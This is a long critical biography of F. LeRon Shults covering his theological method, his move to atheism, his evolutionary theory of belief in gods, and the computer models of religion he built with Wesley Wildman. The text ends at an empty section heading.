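# F. LeRon Shults: from theologian to computational modeler of religion

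## Training and work as a Christian theologian

F. LeRon Shults (born 1965) is an American scholar at the University of Agder in Kristiansand, Norway. He trained as a Christian theologian, taught at an evangelical seminary, and between 1999 and 2011 wrote or edited eleven books on subjects such as God, Christ and the human person. He has since given up Christian belief and now builds computer simulations of religion and society, including models of why people believe in gods. He has built many of these simulations with the philosopher Wesley Wildman.

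Shults's original field was systematic theology, which gives an ordered account of a religion's doctrines and how they fit together, such as what a view of sin implies for a view of salvation. He later took up the cognitive science of religion, which studies religious belief and ritual as products of ordinary, evolved mental processes. He also builds agent-based models, which are computer simulations in which many "agents" follow rules and interact, producing patterns across the group. He usually calls his models "multi-agent artificial intelligence," meaning that their agents have simulated beliefs, emotions and social ties. The term predates chatbots built on language models and refers to something different.

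### Degrees and posts

According to Metanexus' *F. LeRon Shults*, a short biographical note, Shults took a BA in religion and philosophy at Roberts Wesleyan College in 1985 and an MA in theology at Fuller Theological Seminary in 1987. He then earned two doctorates, in education from Walden University (1991) and in theology and philosophy from Princeton Theological Seminary (1998). Baker Publishing Group's *F. LeRon Shults* and the bookseller World of Books' *Books by F. LeRon Shults* wrongly attribute the second doctorate to Princeton University. The seminary is a separate Presbyterian institution in the same town.

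The Walden dissertation was about adult learning in theology. The Princeton dissertation was about the German Lutheran theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, and its title begins *Sub Ratione Dei*, Latin for "under the aspect of God." Shults's first book, *The Postfoundationalist Task of Theology* (1999), grew out of the Princeton dissertation.

Shults held a research fellowship at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, probably in spring 1997. A reposted copy of his CV, *Leron shults biography*, gives that date and lists a paper that he read at Groningen on April 20 of that year, though Metanexus dates the fellowship to 1998. By 2001 he was associate professor of theology at Bethel Theological Seminary in St. Paul, Minnesota. Metanexus also lists a fellowship at Oxford from 2003 to 2005, and the CV shows that he went there in the summers for seminars on science and religion.

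Shults seems to have moved to Norway around the start of 2007. He was still lecturing in the United States in November 2006, and he spoke at a conference in Kristiansand in early February 2007. That year he began directing Transforming Compassion, a research project at Stiftelsen Arkivet, a peace and human rights foundation in the city. At Agder he became professor of theology in the institute for religion, philosophy and history.

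### A method between two theories of knowledge

Much of Shults's early work concerns how a theologian can claim to know something, and why anyone outside the church should take the claim seriously. His answer is postfoundationalism, the view that reasoning has no certain starting points but that people can still judge it across traditions and disciplines. Shults (2003) explains the position in an encyclopedia entry, *Postfoundationalism*, through a dispute about what justifies a belief.

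Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are basic, meaning that they come directly from experience or reason and need no support from other beliefs. All remaining beliefs are inferred from these. Most critics of foundationalism are coherentists, who hold that a belief is justified by fitting in with other beliefs, like a strand in a web. Shults finds both views inadequate. Foundationalists have trouble saying which beliefs are basic, because all beliefs depend so much on one another, and strict coherentists have trouble showing that a whole web of beliefs is true of anything outside itself.

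Foundationalist theologians take passages of Scripture or religious experiences as data and infer doctrines from them. Nonfoundationalists often describe the language and practices of a particular religious community instead. This protects doctrine from criticism by scientists, but Shults thought the protection wasn't worth it, because people outside the community have little reason to take seriously a theology they can't challenge.

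The alternative came largely from J. Wentzel van Huyssteen, a professor of theology and science at Princeton Theological Seminary. Van Huyssteen argues in *Should We Be Trying So Hard to Be Postmodern?* that theology and science are two reasoning strategies that share the same resources of rationality. Shults adopts his claims that people always interpret what they experience and that any claim to knowledge may turn out to be wrong. On this view, a theologian and a biologist can still ask whether each other's explanations make sense.

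Shults develops the position through four pairs: experience and belief, truth and knowledge, individual and community, and explanation and understanding. He holds that the two members of each pair depend on each other, whereas the parties to the old dispute tended to base everything on one of them.

For example, suppose a worshipper feels God's presence during prayer. A foundationalist may treat the feeling as evidence that needs no further support, while a strict coherentist will ask whether the belief that God is present fits with the worshipper's other beliefs. On Shults's account, the worshipper could not have experienced the feeling as God's presence, rather than as calm, without already having some idea of God, so the experience is not neutral evidence. It is still evidence, because experience can challenge the beliefs that shaped it. After years of prayer without any sense of God's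 presence, the same person may begin to doubt. The sensible course is to keep moving between experience and belief, asking whether belief in God explains the experience better than the alternatives do, including any that a psychologist might offer.

To support his view, Shults cites the philosopher Susan Haack, who had reached a similar one outside theology. Haack compares a belief to a crossword entry, which has to fit both its clue and the entries that cross it. The clue stands for experience, and the crossing entries stand for a person's other beliefs.

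Shults treats truth as an ideal that keeps inquiry going, while any particular piece of knowledge stays partial and open to correction. He grants that people learn their standards of good reasoning from a group, such as a church or a profession, but he holds that individuals make judgments and can step back far enough to criticize the standards they learned.

In the nineteenth century the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey made explicit a division of labor in which natural scientists explain facts by general laws and scholars of human affairs seek to understand meaning. Shults follows the philosopher Philip Clayton in holding that every discipline involves both. To understand is to grasp a pattern of meaning intuitively, and to explain is to reconstruct that pattern in theoretical terms. Theologians therefore have to explain as well as describe what believers mean.

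The four pairs describe a balance but give little guidance when the two members of a pair conflict. If psychologists could fully account for the worshipper's experience, it is not obvious what belief in God would still explain. Shults turned to Pannenberg for an example of how a theologian might handle the sciences in practice.

### Reading Pannenberg

Pannenberg wrote about human nature at length in two books. *Anthropology in Theological Perspective* (1983) begins with biology, psychology and the social sciences and examines what their findings imply about religion. The second volume of his *Systematic Theology* covers many of the same topics starting from Christian doctrine. In *Theology, Science, and Relationality* (2001), which summarizes the reading from his 1999 book, Shults argues that two groups of readers had each mistaken one half of Pannenberg's procedure for the whole. One group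 had concluded that Pannenberg based theology on science, and the other that he adjusted the science to fit the theology.

The procedure starts with something scientists can describe without mentioning God. One of Pannenberg's examples is "exocentricity," the human capacity to find one's center outside oneself and to be open to the world beyond one's immediate needs. Pannenberg argues that this openness has no natural stopping point and so requires an infinite reality, though the argument does not establish what that reality is. The theologian then reasons in the other direction, from the Christian account of God. He explains the same openness as a destiny for fellowship with God, which is how Pannenberg interprets the biblical phrase "image of God," and sin as a failure to live up to that destiny.

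Anthropology thus has priority in method, because the argument begins there, while God has priority in substance. Pannenberg calls the change of direction *Aufhebung* ("sublation"), meaning that the later stage cancels the earlier one as a complete account but preserves its content. Shults calls this arrangement an "asymmetric bipolar relational unity," a phrase he borrows from James Loder and Jim Neidhardt. It means that two distinct movements, one of which carries more weight, make up a single task. Shults illustrates it with a Möbius band, a strip of paper twisted once and joined at the ends. A pencil line drawn down the middle covers what look like two sides and comes back to where it started.

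The 2001 article is mainly a reply to the British theologian Jacqui Stewart, who had compared Pannenberg to a magpie, collecting whatever scraps of science suited his theology. Shults points out that Stewart faults the anthropology book for leaving out doctrines that Pannenberg had deliberately saved for the later work. He also points out that she contradicts herself by writing both that Pannenberg assumes science to be true and that he generally accepts no new insights from it.

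This is a persuasive defense of what Pannenberg wrote, but it does less to settle Stewart's underlying worry. If doctrine carries more weight, theologians might reword a doctrine in response to a scientific finding without ever treating the finding as evidence against it. The best evidence to the contrary is a case that Stewart mentions but treats as an exception. Pannenberg accepted the challenge that evolutionary biology poses to belief in a historical Fall, in which the first humans supposedly brought sin into the world. Whether the method allows scientific findings to count against doctrine depends on how many more such cases there are.

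### Reforming the doctrines

In *Reforming Theological Anthropology* (2003), Shults reworks the doctrines of human nature, sin and the image of God in response to both philosophy and science. Aristotle had treated relations as secondary features of substances, which are things that exist in their own right. Later philosophers came to think that what a thing is depends on how it is related to other things, a change Shults calls the "turn to relationality." Traditional theologians often described a person as an immaterial soul joined to a body, with faculties such as intellect and will. That picture is hard to reconcile with neuroscience or with research on how children develop, and Shults replaces it with a self that takes shape through its relations with other people and with God.

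*Reforming the Doctrine of God* (2005) applies similar reasoning to God. Shults criticizes the idea, which took hold in early modern Europe, that God is an immaterial substance with a single mind and the first cause of everything. He thinks this makes God too much like one more object, only larger and earlier than the rest. He draws instead on older ideas about infinity and the Trinity, and on the proposal, common among theologians of Pannenberg's generation, that God relates to the world as its future. On this view, God opens up possibilities for creatures rather than driving events from the past.

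In two books with the psychologist Steven Sandage, Shults brought the method closer to pastoral work. *The Faces of Forgiveness* (2003), which won the Narramore Award from the Christian Association for Psychological Studies, distinguishes between forgiveness as the legal cancellation of a debt or penalty, as a therapeutic letting go of resentment, and as the repair of a relationship. Shults and Sandage think that Christians have relied too heavily on the legal sense, and they connect the psychology of face-to-face contact with biblical language about the face of God. *Transforming Spirituality* (2006) uses theology and psychology to examine how people change spiritually.

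In *Christology and Science* (2008), Shults pairs three central claims about Christ with three sciences. He discusses the incarnation, the claim that God became human in Jesus, alongside evolutionary biology, which makes it difficult to speak of human nature as a fixed essence that God could take on. He pairs the atonement, the claim that Christ's death reconciles people with God, with cultural anthropology and its studies of sacrifice and exchange. Finally, he considers the parousia, Christ's expected return, alongside physical cosmology. Christians once pictured Christ coming down from a heaven above the sky, but modern cosmology includes no such place.

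In all these cases Shults argues that a doctrine took its traditional form from a picture of the world that people no longer hold, and then looks for a form that suits the current one. The sciences influence his revisions more than Stewart's magpie image suggests, but he always reforms the doctrine and never concludes that it has nothing left to explain.

Other theologians objected from the opposite side, arguing that Shults had conceded too much or was solving a problem theology did not have. *Does contemporary theology require a postfoundationalist way of knowing?* (2007), in the *Scottish Journal of Theology*, questioned the need for Shults's middle way. Joshua Boswell made the most extended criticism in his doctoral dissertation at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, *A Critical Analysis of the Theological Method of F. Leron Shults* (2012). He accepted that evangelical theologians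 need to respond to postmodern thought and welcomed the prospect of more conversation with secular academics, but judged that Shults's project fails on biblical fidelity and internal consistency.

The charge about the Bible depends on a premise Shults had already rejected. If every reading of a text is an interpretation and every interpretation is fallible, Scripture cannot serve as a fixed foundation. The charge of inconsistency is harder for him to dismiss, since he accepts consistency as a standard. His method does have at least one tension, because he wants Christian claims to compete openly with other explanations, while the procedure he takes from Pannenberg gives God priority from the outset.

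By the time Boswell's dissertation appeared, Shults's work was changing. He had spent several years on collaborative volumes: *The Evolution of Rationality* (2006), *The Holy Spirit* (2008, with Andrea Hollingsworth), *Philosophy, Science and Divine Action* (2009) and *Christology and Ethics* (2010). The last of the theological books, *Saving Desire* (2011), edited with the Norwegian theologian Jan-Olav Henriksen, includes a chapter by Shults on the atheist philosopher Gilles Deleuze. In the subtitle of an essay published a year later, he called for "a naturalist theology of religions."

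## An evolutionary theory of why people believe in gods

### From Christian theologian to atheist

Shults's change of belief became public between about 2011 and 2014. On November 9, 2011, he lectured in Boston on "Theology After the Birth of God." Wildman (2011), announcing the lecture in *Theology After the Birth of God*, asked how theologians should respond to evidence that ordinary human thinking and social life produce gods, but did not call Shults an atheist. In 2014 Shults published two openly atheist books, one named after the lecture. Shults (2015), in *New Publication*, wrote that several earlier articles had already made his "atheist turn" clear, and that he had spent the first quarter century of his career as a "(more or less) progressive Christian theologian."

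Some Christians learned from a podcast that Shults called himself an atheist, and Walker responded to the episode in *Naturalism is not enough or why transcendence is not the problem*. In May 2015, Shults returned to Homebrewed Christianity for *After The Birth of God with LeRon Shults* (2015), partly to answer the controversy. According to Loma Beat's *PLNU hosts 'Atheism and Apologetics' talk* (2025), he joked to an audience at Point Loma Nazarene University, a Christian university in San Diego, that he had come as a heretic on his last visit and was now a heathen. The student newspaper's report is dated October 8, 2025, but the lecture may be much older, since it closely follows his work from around 2014.

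Shults credits scientific findings about religion, along with philosophical reflection, for his "further progression into atheism." He gave a more personal account in Kendall Cox's *Theology after the Birth of God*, a 2015 symposium on his book of the same name. There he described a "slow de-conversion from theism" without anger, and said he wrote the book out of pleasure at his own liberation and hope for other people's.

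Matt Herndon, a pastor in St. Louis who had studied under Shults, wrote a post asking whether he would become an atheist too. *When Your Favorite Theology Professor Becomes an Atheist* (Brown, 2016) relays Herndon's account that Shults had come to think evolution offers a "much more compelling and probable explanation of religion." Brown compares such stories to a punch in the gut and warns that academic work can become disconnected from life. He also distinguishes Shults from celebrity atheists because Shults had moved away from his former ministry quietly. The former Adventist pastor Ryan Bell was more welcoming, writing on Patheos (2015) that his exchanges with Shults were among his most fruitful of the previous two years.

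### Why he still calls it theology

Shults kept the title of theologian by redefining theology as the criticism and construction of hypotheses about "the conditions for axiological engagement." "Axiological" means having to do with value, so the question is what allows people to judge anything true, good or beautiful. Most theologians have answered by appealing to God. Shults calls that approach "sacerdotal," or priestly, and his own "iconoclastic," because he answers without any supernatural agent. His definition is broad enough to include much of moral philosophy, but it preserves a question he had worked on for years.

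He also thinks theologians have always undermined belief in God without intending to. In *Iconoclastic Theology* he develops this idea using the work of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995), who held that philosophy begins only where people stop appealing to anything above or outside the world. Deleuze called the result a "plane of immanence." Deleuze also thought the most valuable thing religions produce is the atheism they provoke. The book's subtitle, *Gilles Deleuze and the Secretion of Atheism*, refers to that claim.

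Shults finds this process in three groups in the history of Christianity. Logicians exposed contradictions in the idea of an infinite being with intentions, egalitarians challenged oppressive practices, and contemplatives gave up asking God for favors. All three weakened the ordinary picture of God, though they usually retreated when powerful members of their religion objected. Shults had argued in 2005 that theologians made God too much like one more object, and he now carried that criticism through to its conclusion.

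*Theology after the Birth of God* covers the science and gives advice on how to talk about it. Shults proposes explaining the birth of gods, much as parents explain where babies come from, instead of announcing the death of God as atheists have since Nietzsche. He thinks that reminders of death make believers anxious and so strengthen their faith. Drawing on the psychiatrist Murray Bowen's theory of families, he also advises people who are leaving a religion to think for themselves while staying in emotional contact with the group that raised them.

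In Cox's symposium, the philosopher of religion Hollis Phelps found this an odd position for an admirer of Deleuze, who freely reused religious material. Phelps would rather play with old religious ideas, as a child plays with a discarded object, than keep sorting people into believers and unbelievers. Shults replied that his book on Deleuze is largely about that kind of creative reuse, but that the images of gods must be removed first.

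### Two biases

Both books are based on theogonic reproduction theory. "Theogonic" means god-bearing, and Shults uses the word in two senses: gods are born in human minds and then borne, or carried, by human groups. He states the theory most fully in a later book, *Practicing Safe Sects* (Shults, 2018), which defines religion as "shared imaginative engagement with axiologically relevant supernatural agents." Supernatural agents are beings with intentions but no ordinary body, such as gods, ghosts, angels and jinn. They are axiologically relevant if they affect how a group judges and behaves, which Zeus no longer does because hardly anyone now acts with him in mind.

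Shults offers this as a working definition for one line of research and does not claim that it covers everything people call religion. He then divides religion into two tendencies, each of which varies from person to person:

- **Anthropomorphic promiscuity** is the tendency to explain events by supernatural agents. At the other end of the scale is anthropomorphic prudery, a reluctance to do so.
- **Sociographic prudery** is the tendency to rely on the supernatural authorities of one's own group when deciding how people should live. Its opposite is sociographic promiscuity, an openness to other ways of organizing society.

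Combining the two scales gives four quadrants. Shults illustrates two of them with the film *Avatar*, in which a mining company attacks the Na'vi, a forest people on another world.

| | Anthropomorphic promiscuity | Anthropomorphic prudery |
|---|---|---|
| **Sociographic promiscuity** | "Prodigal": many spirits, open to outsiders (the Na'vi) | "Iconoclastic": no spirits, open to outsiders (Shults's atheism) |
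| **Sociographic prudery** | "Sacerdotal": gods who favor one's own group (most religion) | "Penurious": no spirits, closed to outsiders (the company and its soldiers) |

Shults considers the two tendencies convenient groupings rather than natural kinds. He compares them to "weeds," a category that is useful to gardeners but not to botanists. Each tendency contains many smaller mechanisms. Anthropomorphic promiscuity, for example, includes the habits of seeing purposes in natural events and imagining what others are thinking.

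In several earlier essays, the two tendencies were general ones, such as guessing that some hidden agent is present, and did not have to involve gods. In 2018 Shults added supernatural agents and authorities to both definitions. This made the terms more precise, but it also meant that religious people score high on both scales by definition. The empirical support therefore has to come from the smaller mechanisms, which researchers can measure without asking about gods.

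### From a rustle in the grass to a shared god

At Point Loma, Shults explained the first tendency with the example of someone picking berries who hears a rustle in the grass that could be a tiger or the wind. The picker can make two mistakes, running from the wind or ignoring a tiger, and the second is far worse. If ignoring a tiger is 1,000 times as harmful as running needlessly, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a tiger is above 1 in 1,001, even though the picker will usually be running from the wind. Psychologists call this reasoning error management theory. It implies that natural selection can favor a mind that is often wrong, as long as its mistakes do little harm.

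Suspecting a tiger is different from believing in a god, and a person can run without believing anything in particular. Phelps complained that Shults never adequately explains how detecting natural agents turns into positing supernatural ones. Shults's answer is that guessing "agent" has little downside and leads to many further guesses. Once the picker suspects that someone is there, the picker naturally wonders what it wants and whether it is angry. If there are no tracks, the picker may conclude that it was the wind or that it was a spirit, and searching the forest cannot rule out a spirit.

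Most such guesses are soon forgotten, but Shults argues that the ones that last are useful to a group. As a group grows, its members find it harder to watch one another for cheating. Belief in a spirit that sees everything and punishes theft can deter cheating that nobody else would notice. Children tend to trust the adults who raise them, and adults make the belief more convincing by accepting hardship for it, for instance through sacrifices or painful rituals. By this stage the imagined spirit has become a god with a name, rules and a people to protect. Groups that believe in such a god may then cooperate better and outcompete their neighbors.

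Shults derives three predictions from this account. The mechanisms behind belief should be old in evolutionary terms, appear early in childhood and vary among people and circumstances. He finds support for all three. Many animals respond to lifeless things as if they were alive, infants look for faces within days of birth, and church attendance rose after a major earthquake in New Zealand. These are fairly weak tests, since the same three predictions would hold for a fear of snakes. The findings suggest that the mechanisms evolved, but they are much weaker evidence that those mechanisms produce belief in gods.

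### How the biases reinforce each other, and what weakens them

The theory's most distinctive claim is that the two tendencies strengthen each other. If a drought frightens people, they look harder for hidden agents and hold more tightly to their own group. Group rituals then make the agents seem more real, and belief in the agents gives the group's rules more authority.

Shults cites dozens of experiments in support. In one, participants were nearly seven times more likely to bet on the truth of a strange story after seeing someone else bet money on it, which suggests that costly behavior spreads belief. In another, subliminal exposure to words such as "Bible" and "Jesus" increased racial prejudice. Reminders of death strengthened Christians' belief in God and rejection of Allah, and strengthened Muslims' belief in Allah and rejection of the Christian God. When researchers reduced activity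 in a part of the frontal cortex that responds to threats, both belief in God and hostility to outsiders fell.

These results support different conclusions. The betting and subliminal-word experiments show an influence in one direction. The studies of death reminders and brain activity show one cause affecting both tendencies at once, which could happen even if neither affected the other. Following the same people over time would make it easier to establish a loop in which each tendency strengthens the other. Many of the studies rely on priming, in which a brief cue is supposed to change later behavior. Shults cites a meta-analysis of 93 priming studies that found reliable effects on religious participants, but also a reply by Michiel van Elk and colleagues, who argue that a meta-analysis cannot substitute for new experiments whose methods are registered in advance. He also notes that later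 researchers failed to reproduce a reported difference between the effects of "God" and "religion" as cues.

A different difficulty comes from research by Jeremy Ginges and colleagues, who found that support for suicide attacks rose with attendance at religious services but not with regular prayer. This suggests that hostility comes from belonging to a group and that belief in gods contributes little to it. Critics replied that frequency of prayer is a poor measure of belief, especially in some of the Muslim populations in the study. Shults accepts that group loyalty may matter more than belief for violence, but he doubts that anyone could completely separate the two in practice.

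Shults calls forces that weaken belief in gods "theolytic," or god-dissolving. Scientists leave gods out of their explanations, and political philosophers in many democracies leave them out of their proposals. Economic security also tends to go with lower religiosity, as does growing up among adults who rarely make sacrifices for their religious beliefs. Aiyana Willard and Lubomír Cingl compared the Czech Republic with its more religious neighbor Slovakia and found that childhood exposure to such sacrifices, together with churchgoing, accounted for 70% of the difference in belief in God. Globalization can weaken or strengthen belief, because it brings people into friendly contact with other religions but also makes them more aware of their own.

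In Cox's symposium, the radical theologian Clayton Crockett asked whether iconoclasts might ally with people in the "prodigal" quadrant, who believe in spirits but welcome outsiders. He was writing during the 2015 unrest in Baltimore, where believers and atheists were working side by side for justice, and he did not want to divide them. Shults did not directly address the question of alliances. If he is right that belief in spirits and loyalty to one's own group reinforce each other, prodigals should find it hard to stay open to outsiders under stress, which would make an alliance with them less promising than if the link is weak.

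### Does explaining belief count against it?

Philip Clayton, whose account of explanation Shults had once adopted, attacked the book on other grounds. He argued that explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false, and that atheists have psychological motives too. The philosopher Aku Visala added that evolutionary arguments against religious belief could lead to skepticism about all beliefs, since evolution shaped every human faculty.

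Shults replied that the first point is obvious and that his book discusses it as the "genetic fallacy." He claims only that gods become less plausible once there is a good natural explanation for belief in them. He compares this to the story that storks bring babies. Nobody can prove that a stork has never delivered one, he argues, but people who understand pregnancy no longer need the idea.

The comparison works best for gods who are supposed to cause particular events. If an earthquake explains a tsunami, an angry sea god is not needed to explain it. Clayton believes in a ground of all finite things that is "not less than personal," and an account of earthquakes doesn't compete with that belief. He proposed that researchers look for strong correlations between specific psychological factors and specific beliefs, and that believers who claim the experts are mistaken should give way where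 such correlations exist. He exempted believers who say only that their faith is reasonable given their own experience. His position concedes something to Shults but protects the kind of belief that many academic theologians hold.

Clayton also objected that offering believers "the talk" treats them as children. In 2018 Shults replied that pointing out religious biases is no more insulting than pointing out racist ones, and that doing so assumes people can correct them.

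### Is religion now maladaptive?

Shults argues that these tendencies helped small groups of foragers survive but have become "maladaptive" in a growing number of settings. People who blame AIDS on witches may neglect ways to prevent it, and people who expect God to make a new earth may care less about the climate. He also cites a meta-analysis of 55 studies linking religiosity with racism, and a study of 130 developing countries in which armed conflict was six times more likely where religious divisions coincided with other divisions, such as ethnic ones.

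Biologists call a trait maladaptive if it leaves its bearers with fewer surviving descendants. Religion does not seem maladaptive by that standard, and Shults himself cites research on why religious people and some religious groups have more children. His own claim is broader and partly moral. He argues that religion makes it harder for large, mixed societies to solve shared problems. That may be true, but data on survival and reproduction cannot show whether it is.

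The national comparisons don't establish what causes what. More secular democracies tend to have less crime and poverty, but Shults also cites evidence that insecurity makes people more religious. Religion could then be partly a response to social problems, and people who lost it without becoming more secure might be worse off.

There is also evidence that religion does people good, some of it in Shults's own sources. In these, rituals increase cooperation, belief in a controlling God helps people who doubt their own abilities stay committed to their goals, and people in Mauritius gave more to charity in a religious setting. Shults replies that such generosity goes mainly to members of one's own group. He also grants that religions have given people meaning, art and social cohesion, but asks whether any of these depends on believing in invisible beings who watch over a particular group.

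The idea that people detect too many agents has also been questioned. Marjaana Lindeman and colleagues found that belief depended less on a talent for imagining other minds than on a tendency to confuse mental and physical things, such as by treating a lifeless object as if it had thoughts. Other psychologists have begun to test whether feeling threatened makes people detect more agents, as the story of the tiger requires. Shults says he is defending only the broader claim that some set of evolved biases leads people to see intentions where there are none, and that he is not defending any one mechanism. This means a single failed experiment would not refute the theory, but it also makes it harder to say what result would.

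Shults cites the Sunday Assembly, a movement of godless congregations that began in Britain, and the Syntheists in Scandinavia as evidence that people can have community without gods. These groups show that such communities are possible, but it would take longer to find out whether they can match churches in keeping members, supporting them in hard times and passing on their values to children.

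## Simulating religion with Wesley Wildman

### From a hotel in Turkey to a computing center

Wesley Wildman, who had announced Shults's 2011 lecture in Boston, also came to the study of religion through the church. His *Curriculum Vita* (2025) lists a first degree in mathematics, physics and computer science from Flinders University in Australia, several years as a minister in Sydney and California, and a doctorate in the philosophy of religion in 1993. He has taught at Boston University since then, and in 2007 he founded the Center for Mind and Culture, a Boston research institute.

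Wildman had used quantitative methods on religious history before he and Shults built simulations together. In a 2013 study, he and three colleagues examined a long-running dispute among historians over whether violence among the Anabaptists, radical Protestants of the sixteenth century, passed down from older congregations to newer ones or spread through traveling preachers. The study favored the first explanation. In the podcast interview *Modelling Religion and the Integration of the Sciences and the Humanities*, Wildman (2017) said that such a result "doesn't prove anything, but it shifts the burden of proof."

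Shults and Wildman turned to simulation in 2012, according to Nautilus' *Atheism, the Computer Model*. While attending a conference at Çatalhöyük, a large Neolithic settlement in Turkey, they spent a week at their hotel arguing about what a model would have to include to test religion's role in the town's development. Wildman could write crude models but wanted better computers than his theology school had. The two approached the Virginia Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Center at Old Dominion University, which usually worked on subjects such as shipping and alternative energy.

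Saikou Diallo, a researcher there, liked the problem because it was hard to put into algorithms. He asked how anyone could follow an instruction to "stir in a little bit of love." His solution was to model theories about why people have feelings, rather than the feelings themselves.

Diallo and his colleague Ross Gore, a computer scientist, provided the engineering skills. Gore said that the team often built a smaller model than planned but still learned a surprising amount from it. Justin Lane, then at Oxford, worked on the cognitive science of religion and computer modeling, and Shults cites a 2013 paper by Lane for the phrase "multi-agent artificial intelligence." Wildman led the first large project and Shults led the second. Shults joked to the Center for Mind and Culture that simulation was "the methodology from which I was separated at birth." He also contributed much of the theory,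 including the two tendencies from his theogonic reproduction theory.

The first project was the Modeling Religion Project, which ran from mid-2015 to mid-2018. Boston University's *What Computer Modeling Can Tell Us about Religion* puts its grant at $2.4 million, most of it from the John Templeton Foundation. The grant paid for a $55,000 computer that the team called "the Beast." According to the foundation, the project's two main goals were to build a platform on which scholars could create simulations without writing code and to model religion's role in large changes of civilization. The team was still refining the platform when the project ended.

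The Research Council of Norway gave about $2 million to the second project, Modeling Religion in Norway (MODRN). In *Simulating Secularities*, Shults (2021) dates the project from mid-2016 to mid-2019. Norwegian officials wanted to know how to integrate refugees, many of them Muslim, into a largely secular country.

### A model of fear and ritual

One of the team's early models deals with terror management theory, a psychological account of how people cope with knowing that they will die. Its proponents hold that people relieve this anxiety by clinging to their culture's view of the world and to their own self-esteem. Shults cites experiments from this research, in which people are reminded of death, to support his own theory. In *Modelling terror management theory* (2017), Shults, Lane and colleagues tried to specify a mechanism that would produce the religious part of people's response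 to mortality.

The models used four kinds of hazard. Threats from outsiders and infection raise sociographic prudery (loyalty to one's own group), while natural disasters and predators raise anthropomorphic promiscuity (readiness to see supernatural agents at work). An individual's religiosity is the sum of the two scores. The team named the models NAHUM, after the biblical prophet who promised that a wrathful God would destroy his people's enemies.

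The first version of the model represents one average person. Each hazard has an intensity and a frequency, and each encounter raises the person's religiosity. Religiosity also depends on how quickly the person gets used to threats and how quickly the effect fades afterward. The researchers chose four patterns of religiosity (steady, rising, falling and cyclical) and had a computer search for settings that would produce each one, rather than fitting the settings to measurements of real people.

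The search found settings for all four. Religiosity held steady when threats were very mild and the person got used to them quickly. In the best solution for rising religiosity, the person got used to threats far more slowly, and threats from outsiders were about 43 times as intense and more than four times as frequent. Shults and his colleagues thought the cyclical pattern, in which threats drive religiosity up and ritual brings it back down, was closest to what psychologists usually find.

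The model shows that the mechanism is coherent and can produce familiar behavior. But because it can make religiosity rise, fall, cycle or stay the same, it is compatible with almost anything a psychologist might observe. To test it, researchers would have to measure the threats and personal traits first, then see whether the predicted pattern followed.

The second version is an agent-based model with 100 agents in two groups. Each agent starts with scores between 1 and 10 on the two tendencies and has a separate tolerance for each hazard. Agents wander at random until a threat exceeds their tolerance. A stressed agent then looks for nearby members of its own group with similar religiosity and joins them in a ritual, which relieves the stress and moves the participants' scores toward their average.

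Suppose an agent scores 5 for anthropomorphic promiscuity and 6 for sociographic prudery, and has a low tolerance for contagion (the numbers here are invented). A possibly infectious outsider comes near and the agent becomes stressed. It finds two companions for a ritual, one scoring 6 and 6 and the other 6 and 8. The three average about 5.7 and 6.7. If the ritual moves the agent halfway toward those averages, its scores become about 5.3 and 6.3, and its religiosity rises from 11 to about 11.7. After the next threat, it will look for slightly more religious companions.

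In experiments on real people, reminders of death tend to increase explicit belief mainly among those who are already religious. The team therefore expected highly religious agents to gain more under stress than the others. It reported success because agents who started low never reached the highest scores, but the averages are less favorable. Agents who began between 1 and 3 on anthropomorphic promiscuity finished at an average of 2.72, and those who began between 7 and 10 finished at 7.20. Given how the model assigns starting scores, the first group would have begun at about 2.3 on average and the second at about 8. The least religious agents therefore rose a little and the most religious fell, as one would expect when rituals pull everyone toward an average. The researchers also write that ritual can never take an agent below its starting score, which is hard to reconcile with their report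 of an agent that began at 7 or above and ended at 3.12.

Another experiment searched for the conditions that produce the largest and smallest ritual gatherings. The largest formed when one group made up 99% of the population and its members were alike and easily frightened. The smallest formed when the groups were almost equal in size and their members were more varied and more tolerant of hazards. The effect of group size is partly built into the model, since agents hold rituals only with their own group, and a group of 99 can form a bigger gathering than a group of 51.

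Shults and his colleagues acknowledge that the model includes neither agents with very low or no religiosity nor secular ways of coping with death. Because ritual is the only relief available, the simulation can't show whether religion relieves the fear of death better than alternatives such as family or patriotism. Wildman told Boston University that the team would compare the output with real increases in religious observance after frightening events such as the 2011 earthquake in New Zealand. That would be a stronger test than reproducing general trends from the literature.

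### Did religion help build the first towns?

The model that Shults and Wildman had argued about in Turkey became the Neolithic Social Investment Model, which they presented in *Simulating Religious Entanglement and Social Investment in the Neolithic* (2018), a chapter in a volume edited by the archaeologist Ian Hodder. It is a system-dynamics model, which tracks how many people are in each of several categories and how fast they move between them, without simulating individuals. In this model, people move from hunting and gathering to settled farming, which requires them to invest much more in their community. According to Reading Religion's *Religion, History, and Place in the Origin of Settled Life*, the hypothesis is that religion helped by giving people "historical depth and attachment to place."

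The team varied 15 to 20 settings, including birth rates, the number of required rituals, the available technology and the severity of punishment, and drew on archaeological evidence for each. One theory they tested was the psychologist Ara Norenzayan's "Big Gods" hypothesis that belief in powerful, moralizing gods allows people to cooperate beyond their own clan. Over hundreds of thousands of runs, the simulated towns that held together had almost always reached a point where religious symbols and behavior competed with kinship as a source of identity and cooperation. Wildman concluded that without religion the move to farming either doesn't happen or is much harder and depends more on luck.

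He suggests several reasons. Demanding rituals show who is willing to contribute, so the group can exclude people who take its benefits and give nothing back. Shared beliefs also make it easier to live in view of strangers. These explanations are reasonable, but the modelers built into the rules the assumption that ritual and supernatural monitoring increase cooperation. The runs add an estimate of how much that assumption matters when it interacts with birth rates, technology and other factors.

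When Nautilus described the project to Timothy Whitmarsh, a British historian of ancient atheism, he asked whether the models could account for a community that formed its bonds without religion. He was also skeptical about graphing past levels of belief, because for long periods historians have only "the dominant, official view of things." Even the Greeks, who left an unusually full record, left no surveys of belief. The problem is worse for Çatalhöyük, whose inhabitants left no writing, so archaeologists can count shrines and burials but can't tell how many people privately doubted.

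Wildman says that the models mostly do not represent specific historical moments. This answers the complaint about missing numbers if the aim is only to show that religion could have eased the transition. The complaint still applies to a claim that religion did so at Çatalhöyük, and Whitmarsh's first question remains open. A useful check would be to give the simulated towns a secular institution as good as religion at monitoring and binding people, and see how many towns survive.

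### Forecasting belief in 22 countries

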